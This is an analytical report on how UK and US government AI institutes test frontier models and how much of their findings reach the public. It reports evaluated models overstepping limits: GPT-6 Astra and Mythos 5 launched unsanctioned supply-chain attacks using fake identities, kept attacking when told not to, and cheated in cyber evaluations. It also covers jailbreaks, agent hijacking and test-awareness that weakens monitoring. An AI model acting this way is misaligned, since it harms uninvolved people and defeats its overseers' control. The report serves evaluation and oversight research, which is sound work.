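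Cotra accepts that some redactions and gaps are unavoidable. The Hugging Face report, for example, explained its methods but omitted the prompts and code. Her argument and McCandlish's conflict less than they seem to, because she mainly wants companies to share how they manage risk, while he wants them to withhold how they speed up research. Evidence that AI research is about to accelerate is relevant to both risk management and research methods.

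METR's earlier reviews provide criteria for judging redactions. In March 2026, METR considered the scope and justification of the redactions, among other things. In October 2025, it had also considered whether the public report accurately showed where the redactions were.

The November redactions are well marked. METR says its table or text describes every redaction important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hid. Their scope is too broad, since they removed most of the best evidence. They are only partly justified, because Anthropic has a good reason to hide its methods but a weaker one to hide finer estimates of a pace it has already let METR disclose.

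Anthropic's August risk report shows how withholding an estimate can mislead. The public version said only that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to a doubling, and the omitted information would hardly have helped a rival speed up its own research.

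Anthropic could make the November findings easier to trust without publishing its methods. It could show the full 100-page report to a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, who would say publicly whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions. This would test METR's judgement but not the accuracy of the data, since both evaluators would rely on figures from Anthropic. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the company.

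Anthropic may have less room to redact METR's future reports. McCandlish said that the November study was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. UA.News reports that under the embedded terms, Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, and the three it names cover material that METR's team can't see anyway. If the categories don't also include training methods and computing figures, Anthropic could no longer make many of the redactions it made in November. However, Reuters describes the three only as limits on access, so Anthropic may be able to redact other material too.

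## How partnerships with government AI institutes work

Someone outside the developer needs to read redacted findings in full, and a government institute could do this because taxpayers fund it and its staff are used to keeping secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards off. But no law requires developers to give either institute a model, so both institutes, like independent researchers, depend on terms that developers accept.

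### UK AISI

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute since then to test the company's most capable models. The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It answers to ministers and can't make rules or impose fines.

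In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. The same plan included an agreement with Anthropic, described in ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. The change affected tests of unreleased models less than the new name suggests, because the institute was already testing biological and cyber capabilities in 2024.

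Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI "has no legal power to compel companies to share models" and that only new legislation could change that. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

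A statute would help less in Britain than in the United States. The committee notes that firms in the US and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a strong reason to cooperate on the models they want to sell there, but this condition would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own staff in California.

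### CAISI

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, was also created in November 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It reached its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

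The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the new priorities as American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI systems. The centre kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for national security risks.

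On 5 May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the administration's instructions. The agreements cover testing before and after release, research, and information sharing. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

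The announcement gives no minimum period for a test and no rule on who may publish the results. It also doesn't say what changed in the renegotiation, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI now have more or fewer obligations to CAISI than in 2024. CAISI is also industry's main point of contact in the US government. Developers may find it convenient to go to one office for both tests and advice, but CAISI has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

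### What the UK memoranda promise

DSIT has published memoranda with three developers, each a few minutes' read: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
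|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025, a day after signing | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Models | No promise of access | No promise of access | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI |
| Information | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks; use of Anthropic's data on how people use AI at work | "May include" a new programme for sharing technical information | More exchange on capabilities, signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and security risks |
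| Staff | No right to interview employees | No right to interview employees | No right to interview employees, though engineers may help government departments |
| Confidentiality | No terms | No terms | Data protection law applies; personal data needs a separate agreement |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

Google DeepMind's promise is the most specific, but "priority" could mean access before the public, before other testers, or before the company has decided to release the model. The memorandum doesn't specify a number of days or whether the institute gets a version without safeguards. OpenAI committed to the least, because "may include" leaves it free to share nothing new.

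All three documents allow for separate binding agreements. The Google DeepMind memorandum is "without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements", and the other two have similar wording. This is standard legal language and doesn't prove that such agreements exist. But somebody must have settled how the institute stores a secret model and who may see the results, since no company would hand over a model with only these memoranda to protect it. Those terms remain unpublished. The government could release most of them, such as the minimum notice, the length of a test and the rules on publication, without revealing anything about a model.

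The memoranda mainly cover subjects other than the institute's safety work. Anthropic's begins with Claude helping people find government services, OpenAI's covers infrastructure and growth, and Google DeepMind's includes a possible "Gemini for Government". DSIT therefore wants these companies' products and investment while its institute looks for dangers in their models. The Google DeepMind document says that taking part will neither help nor hurt the company when it competes for contracts. That protects rival bidders, but a minister who has just announced a partnership may still be reluctant to criticise the partner.

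### The steps of an evaluation

When an institute wants to test a model before release, the developer decides whether and when to give it access. An agreement makes this routine, but the developer can still refuse if the agreement is voluntary. The institute decides whether the model is worth its staff's time, and it can bring in other specialists. At CAISI, experts from across the US government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

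The two sides then agree on which version to test and with what safeguards. The developer makes the final decision because it controls the model. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI did not get such versions of the Gemini models that AI Lab Watch wrote about in 2024. An institute also needs to test the normal version to find out how much of the model's ability a determined user could reach.

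A developer may also continue training a model after it gives the institute a checkpoint. The released model may then be more capable than the one the institute tested, and the institute will find out only if the developer tells it or if it repeats the tests after release.

The institute has the most freedom when choosing and running the tests. It can keep its questions secret and reuse them on another company's model. Its main constraint is time. UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

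The institute then gives its findings to the developer, ideally early enough to act on before release. The developer tries to reproduce them and decides what to fix. A fix needs a second test, because a patch that blocks one jailbreak may not block a slightly reworded version. If the findings arrive two days before release, there may be time for the patch but not for the second test. Neither the UK memoranda nor NIST's announcement establishes who then decides whether to publish a summary.

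If the developer allows five days for testing instead of twenty, the institute can drop some tests, decline to give an overall judgement, or ask a minister to call the company, but it can't postpone the release. Agreeing a minimum testing period for every major model in advance would help, because the institute wouldn't have to bargain each time with a company that had already announced a release date.

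The institute has even less power if a developer reads a finding and releases the model unchanged. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The institute can warn ministers and help security agencies prepare for the model's release. It can also criticise the company publicly if its agreement allows this, but the company may then be slower to offer its next model.

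CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has stronger powers than CAISI and reportedly ordered the suspension of Fable 5. A company that ignores a CAISI finding therefore risks a reaction from the department. UK AISI has no such backing, and the MPs' list of gaps includes the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's release.

### Three evaluations

The joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 followed nearly all of these steps. UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute tested the model before its release on 22 October, gave Anthropic their findings, and published a joint report on 19 November. They tested the model's capabilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as its safeguards. On UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking challenges, the model succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best of the other models tested. The US institute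 found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

Anthropic released the model anyway. This was reasonable because the model failed most apprentice-level challenges, so a user who jailbroke it would not have gained much. The case also shows that an institute's finding about safeguards means little without a finding about capabilities. The institutes called their results preliminary, partly because they had limited time.

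OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its work with CAISI and UK AISI had led to fixes. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response to some of them. This is good evidence that the institutes find real problems that a company has missed. It is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to unwelcome findings in general, such as a finding that it should delay a model by six months, because OpenAI could fix the security flaws with little effort and had strong reasons to do so.

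UK AISI published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute used two kinds of test. The first was capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could solve a year earlier. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first scouting the network to taking it over. UK AISI estimated that it would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

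In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier version had never completed.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally good at the network attack, a gap as large as three versus six successes would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The industrial simulation results also suggest improvement, but they come from equally few attempts. The results are much better evidence that the model can sometimes carry out a long attack without help, since one success is enough to show that.

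UK AISI's tests don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI could add defenders to the simulation without extra access from Anthropic, but it would need Anthropic's help to find out whether Anthropic's monitors would catch a customer using the model to attack a network.

### What an institute can add

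A government can use classified knowledge that no developer or nonprofit has. A biologist can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct, but an official who has read intelligence reports may know which step has defeated people who tried to build a biological weapon. An answer that helps with that step is far more dangerous than it looks. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, although the instructions it was given in June 2025 concerned unclassified evaluations.

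The drawback is that the institute may be unable to explain its reasoning. A developer could receive a warning about one group of questions without learning why they matter, so it couldn't check the warning or write a precise filter. Giving security clearances to a few of the developer's staff would solve part of this problem, but colleagues without clearances who decide on the release would have to take the result on trust.

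Institutes also work with several companies over many years. Because UK AISI ran Mythos Preview and earlier models through the same simulated attack, it could measure progress in a way that separate company tests can't. An evaluator under contract to one developer may not be allowed to use what it learned at another, but an institute can warn its government about a weakness common to all the developers without naming any of them. UK AISI's methods also spread through Inspect, its free software for running tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use it.

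An institute can also take what it learns to people with power. In late November 2026, UK AISI's directors warned the government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, and published the letter's warning two days later. METR can publish the same conclusion, but it can't arrange for a prime minister to question a developer's chief executive.

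Because UK AISI is publicly funded, developers can't threaten its budget, but ministers can change its priorities, as they did in 2025. Institutes also need staff whom developers would pay far more. UK AISI has recruited well despite lower salaries, while CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISI has to cover every leading American developer with less money than one large bank spends on compliance.

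### How far the access reaches beyond models

The published agreements mostly cover model testing and contain few commitments about internal safety data. Google DeepMind's memorandum goes furthest, because the signs of accelerating progress it covers could include figures on how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic heavily redacted figures of this kind from METR's November study. Isaac and Larter also write that Google DeepMind will share "proprietary models, data and ideas" to speed up joint research on subjects such as chain-of-thought monitoring. However, a company can share a lot of data for a research project without sharing anything that would let the institute check its safety claims.

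The institutes have received more than the memoranda require. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic shared safety classifiers and known vulnerabilities with both institutes, so that testers could attack the safeguards more efficiently. This is internal safety data, but it concerns the products users will get, not what happens inside the companies.

None of the published documents gives an institute access to monitoring logs, incident files or training records, or lets it interview employees privately. Unpublished agreements could allow any of these. If they don't, UK AISI could measure precisely how well a model hacks and still be unable to answer Casar's question about how often Anthropic's models had left their containers. Testing the finished Opus 4.6 would also not have uncovered the January attack by an early version, because the evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts.

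Going by published information, by late 2026 the nonprofit METR had wider access to Anthropic than either government did. An institute could ask for the same terms, and its security-cleared officials could also see material that METR can't, such as evidence about foreign attempts to steal model weights. Companies might resist because officials who learn of an offence may have to report it. Companies might also fear that what they tell a testing body will reach a regulator, and that is a good reason to write down in advance who in government may see the material.

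A law that covered only model access would leave most of this gap open. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee rightly treats incident reporting, controls on models used inside companies, independent checks of safety claims and whistleblower protection as separate problems from model access. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers that the two institutes lack, though those powers raise their own difficulties.

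### What changed in the United States in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The government dismissed the first within days of hiring them in April, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as well, the Associated Press reports. Developers can keep sending models while CAISI has no permanent director, but a temporary one is in a weak position to insist on more time or to object when a company ignores a finding.

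The centre also became more closed. In June the administration told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to people cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. More than a month later the text was still secret, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). There are reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, but hardly any to hide how long the government has access to a model or what a developer agrees to do after a bad result.

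By November the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had begun to give informal reports to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

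A finding that reaches the White House on the same day is more likely to delay a dangerous release, but it is also easier to suppress if the company has friends there. The centre's old position inside a standards agency gave it little power but some distance from politics. Its technical staff could keep some of that distance if they gave every developer a signed copy of their findings before anyone outside the centre could edit them.

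Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the administration also encourages companies to hire their own evaluators. One role is classified work, which METR and Apollo can't do. For ordinary tests, the overlap is useful unless secrecy keeps government testers from comparing results with the other evaluators, in which case it's wasteful.

### What changed in Britain in 2026

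In September 2026 UK AISI learned that its agreements guaranteed little. On 24 September Politico reported, citing two anonymous sources, one of them a senior administration official, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. A year earlier, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the British government on technology, the two countries had promised to advance the partnership between their institutes and exchange staff.

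Such a request can take away most of the second tester's time even if nobody refuses access. If a company allows four weeks for testing before release and the US review takes three, UK AISI has one week left. It then has to choose between repeating the American tests to check the results and running new ones.

Accounts differ on how much access the institute lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the administration blocked access for all testing bodies outside the US. Ministers never confirmed a general loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. UK AISI confirmed a gap in access for only one model, Mythos 5.1. In a September letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, it wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access"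 to the model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days. They probably counted from Politico's article to a Telegraph article on 11 October about a change of mind in Washington, since the two were published exactly 17 days apart. The interruption could have been longer, because the request must have come before Politico heard of it.

The British government regained access through diplomacy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said officials had worked with the US government and the companies at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. On 12 October he announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", but he didn't list the others. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, and the companies named in the reported request were OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement is therefore good evidence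 that testing had resumed, but it doesn't establish that the institute had the newest models from those two companies. Narayan also said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

He also proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. This could eventually give the government some of the internal safety data that its agreements leave out. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the duty to report might apply only to operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked. A hospital, for example, could report that its computers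 failed but not why an agent attacked it, because it doesn't have the agent's transcripts.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to rely less on early access, and suggest that it build up the British AI testing industry and do research on verification. This is sensible as insurance, since that work would survive another request from Washington, but it would be a poor substitute for early access. Few bodies other than UK AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model with its safeguards off and report the results directly to a government. Private testers would still work on whatever terms the developers offered, even if there were more of them.

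On 30 November Burnham told MPs that he would seek an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists among its aims that developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. UK AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In the meantime Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they could decline.

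## What the public learns from a partnership and from direct disclosure

After UK AISI tests a model, the public may get a full technical report, a few paragraphs in the developer's system card, or nothing. The developer and ministers can learn the same facts whatever the public gets. The table compares a partnership that stays closed with publication by the developer or the institute.

| | Closed partnership | Public disclosure |
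|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence | The institute's testers, the developer and the officials they brief | Anyone, though usually only in summary |
| Who can reproduce it | The developer, or another institute with the same access | Anyone with the right version of the model, the prompts and the scoring code, which few outsiders have |
| Who can publish it | Whoever the agreement allows | The developer or the institute, after which anyone can quote and criticise it |
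| Who can act on it | The developer, ministers and security agencies | Customers, other developers, legislators and courts as well |
| Who answers if it is wrong | The institute's directors, in private | The named authors, in public |

A test from late 2026 illustrates how publishing a result changes who can act on it. UK AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released that year to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI published the result on 1 December and that the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The centre could have given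 the same advice if the result had stayed secret, but companies would have had little reason to act quickly.

### GPT-6 Astra in both channels

OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, along with a *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) that said the model was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor, and better at staying within its authorised scope. The overview did not mention that in UK AISI's simulations, Astra had attacked people who had nothing to do with its task. Readers had to find that in the much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026).

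UK AISI published its own report on 28 September, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people install. The researchers gave Astra difficult hacking challenges against a listed set of networks, usually with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the response to every command, so no real person was at risk. The researchers generated 100 such scenarios and ran each five times with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off.

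Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra sometimes created fake identities, or made harmless contributions first to win the trust of a project's maintainer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes these as completed attacks, but the count includes attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. Many other runs ended when Astra couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA or get a disposable email address, so longer runs might have produced a higher figure.

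UK AISI designed the scenarios to draw the behaviour out and switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of it, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would do this for a customer. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable because both models took the same test, but they may have differed simply because Astra was quicker to suspect a simulation.

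Readers who relied on OpenAI's card got a milder picture. The card reported an earlier UK AISI count of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%, which fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions were more explicit about internet access. For its September report, UK AISI used the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks and added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, a sixfold drop compared with the thirtyfold drop in the card's figures.

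The institute had made its simulations more realistic in the meantime, and the two counts may not cover quite the same actions, so the difference doesn't mean OpenAI hid anything. But the card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no update to the institute's figures.

OpenAI had grounds for calling Astra better aligned. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI set extremely hard hacking problems and left an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. UK AISI's contrary result can also be true, because a model may leave a nearby server alone and still attack a stranger's software project. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts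 Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, says that OpenAI's findings support better behaviour in the tested settings but not in every environment. OpenAI already had UK AISI's result when it wrote the overview and should have included it there.

Some of the evidence did not reach the public through either the partnership or direct disclosure. UK AISI published hand-picked excerpts from Astra's reasoning and five example starting scenarios, but outsiders would need the full transcripts to check its count of the attacks. The institute didn't measure how many of the attacks OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped. Its agreement with OpenAI is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute was free to publish on launch day. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing reports on leading models in June, so anything it learned about Astra would probably reach the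 public only through OpenAI.

### What different readers could conclude

A legislator could fairly conclude that Astra's training alone does not reliably keep it from attacking outsiders, and that the public therefore depends on OpenAI's classifiers, monitors and sandboxes. The legislator could not learn from either publication how well those defences work inside OpenAI. The obvious next question, close to the one Casar asked Anthropic, is how often the monitors have stopped such an attack during internal use. UK AISI can't answer it from its simulations.

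A researcher at a rival developer could build a similar test from the published method and run it on the rival's own models with the safeguards off. An academic would learn less from repeating the test on Astra, because the public version has its safeguards on. If that version attacked nobody, the academic couldn't easily tell whether the model had behaved well or a filter had blocked an attack.

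Customers could learn how to run agents more safely. In the ten hardest scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. An automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A company that leaves agents running overnight with a similar reply should change it to a refusal. It should also cut off any internet access the task doesn't need, since Astra still attacked in 4 of 49 runs after UK AISI had spelled out the limits.

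### When the institute published its own failure

UK AISI designed the Astra test partly in response to an accident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes how on 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the developers' cyber classifiers.

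In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

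By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The percentages are unreliable because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The report embarrassed UK AISI as well as the two developers. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear unsolvable to the agent unless it went out of bounds.

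UK AISI published all this within a week, but it may have had little choice. The malicious code was on a public website, and the institute had to notify GitHub and help alert the users the agent had contacted, any of whom could have gone to the press. Two other publications are better evidence that it is willing to embarrass developers, since few outsiders would have known to ask for them. One is the Astra report. In the other, published in July, the institute said that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

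The follow-up investigation was less favorable to Anthropic than the first report. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment before the attack and gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would cause harm.

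One possible explanation is that Anthropic's alignment training worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. The researchers left this open because settling it would require detailed information about the training.

### Testing without results

OpenAI's card for Astra included unflattering figures from UK AISI. A card can also name a government tester without giving any results, which leaves readers to rely on the tester's reputation alone. One card doesn't show how common either practice is.

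Between January and 26 October 2026, UK AISI's blog had four posts about testing a single named model: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. None was about a Google model, although Narayan had announced on 12 October that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon. An announcement like this can reassure people well before they have any result to read. Counting these posts understates what the institute has made public, because some posts cover several models and other results appear in developers' cards. Readers may know some of its other evaluations only by their conclusions. In a 2026 post about open-weight models, for example, UK AISI cited internal evaluations from 2025 which had found that those models lagged the best by 6 to 10 months.

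### The case for closed partnerships

The strongest reason for secrecy is that developers need time to fix faults before attackers learn of them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had published the attack immediately, it would have given criminals a working method.

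This argument justifies a delay until the fault is fixed, and OpenAI fixed these two within one business day. Other fixes take longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra found two unknown vulnerabilities during a test and used them in an attack. OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who would have to write the fixes. The length of a delay should therefore depend on how long the fix takes, but someone other than the developer should be able to end the delay if the fix never comes.

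Some details should never become public, such as a model's useful answers about making a pathogen more dangerous. An institute can leave these out and still publish findings the public can understand. In its first trends report, in December 2025, UK AISI disclosed that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. It also reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any harmful request, had risen from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

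Companies may also share more if they expect the information to stay confidential than if they expect it to be published. For example, UK AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, but Apollo Research could not read Astra's when it assessed that model and had to compare Astra with an older model instead.

So far, however, publishing criticism doesn't seem to have cost UK AISI its access. After the August report, Anthropic worked closely with the institute on the investigation of Mythos 5, which also covered the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with their classifiers off. After the Astra report, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's safeguards. The September interruption followed a reported request from the White House, and neither company is known to have asked for the interruption. Although this evidence covers only two companies over a few months,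 and either could be withholding files that the institute doesn't know exist, anyone who claims that publication drives companies away should be able to cite an example.

### The case against them

The main objection to closed results is that outsiders can't check them, and institutes make mistakes. In Zero Energy, UK AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Help Net Security could report this, and readers could take it into account, because the institute disclosed it. If the result had stayed private, OpenAI might have been the only outsider able to notice the error, and developers have much less reason to look for errors in favorable results than in unfavorable ones.

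A second tester bound by the same secrecy could catch many such errors, but the public would still have to trust both testers. The British and American institutes checked some models together in 2024, and UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts of the July incident.

Critics also say that closed partnerships leave institutes dependent on the companies. Any outsider who wants to test an unreleased model has this problem, and an institute at least has its own funding and can complain to a minister. But secrecy makes the dependence worse, because the institute can't object publicly if a company halves its testing time. UK AISI's public confirmation that it had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 put some pressure on everyone involved.

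The government's own interests are a more serious problem, because DSIT also wants these companies' investment. Ministers do have reasons to take the danger seriously, since governments have been victims too. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal, according to Help Net Security. A minister can sincerely want both growth and safety, but when the two conflict, voters can't judge the minister's choice unless they know what the testers found.

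Finally, hearing that a model was tested can reassure people even when the test showed little. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could see its chain of thought for only two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence either way. Yet a company could truthfully advertise that Apollo had tested the model, and most people would take that as a good sign.

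OpenAI deserves credit for printing Apollo's warning in the system card, but far fewer people read a system card than a launch announcement. It would help if companies gave an outside tester's most important finding and most important limitation wherever they name the tester.

### Middle courses

Institutes can publish their findings after a delay. This makes sense for flaws that someone can fix, but less sense for findings about a model's behaviour, because customers need those when they decide how to use the model. UK AISI's report on Astra came out 25 days after the release, and until then the public had only the card's lower figures. The institute may have needed that time to improve its simulations. It would be better if agreements let institutes publish findings about behaviour on release day, marked as preliminary if necessary, and correct them later.

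A short summary can be useful if it includes the limits on the tester's access. In OpenAI's card, UK AISI reported that Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, up from about 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch what the model doesn't write down. The institute added that it had not had time to test whether Astra evaded monitors during long tasks, and that its estimate might be too high if the model had seen similar problems in training. A developer gives up almost nothing by stating these limits, and they keep readers from mistaking a warning sign for proof that Astra evades monitors.

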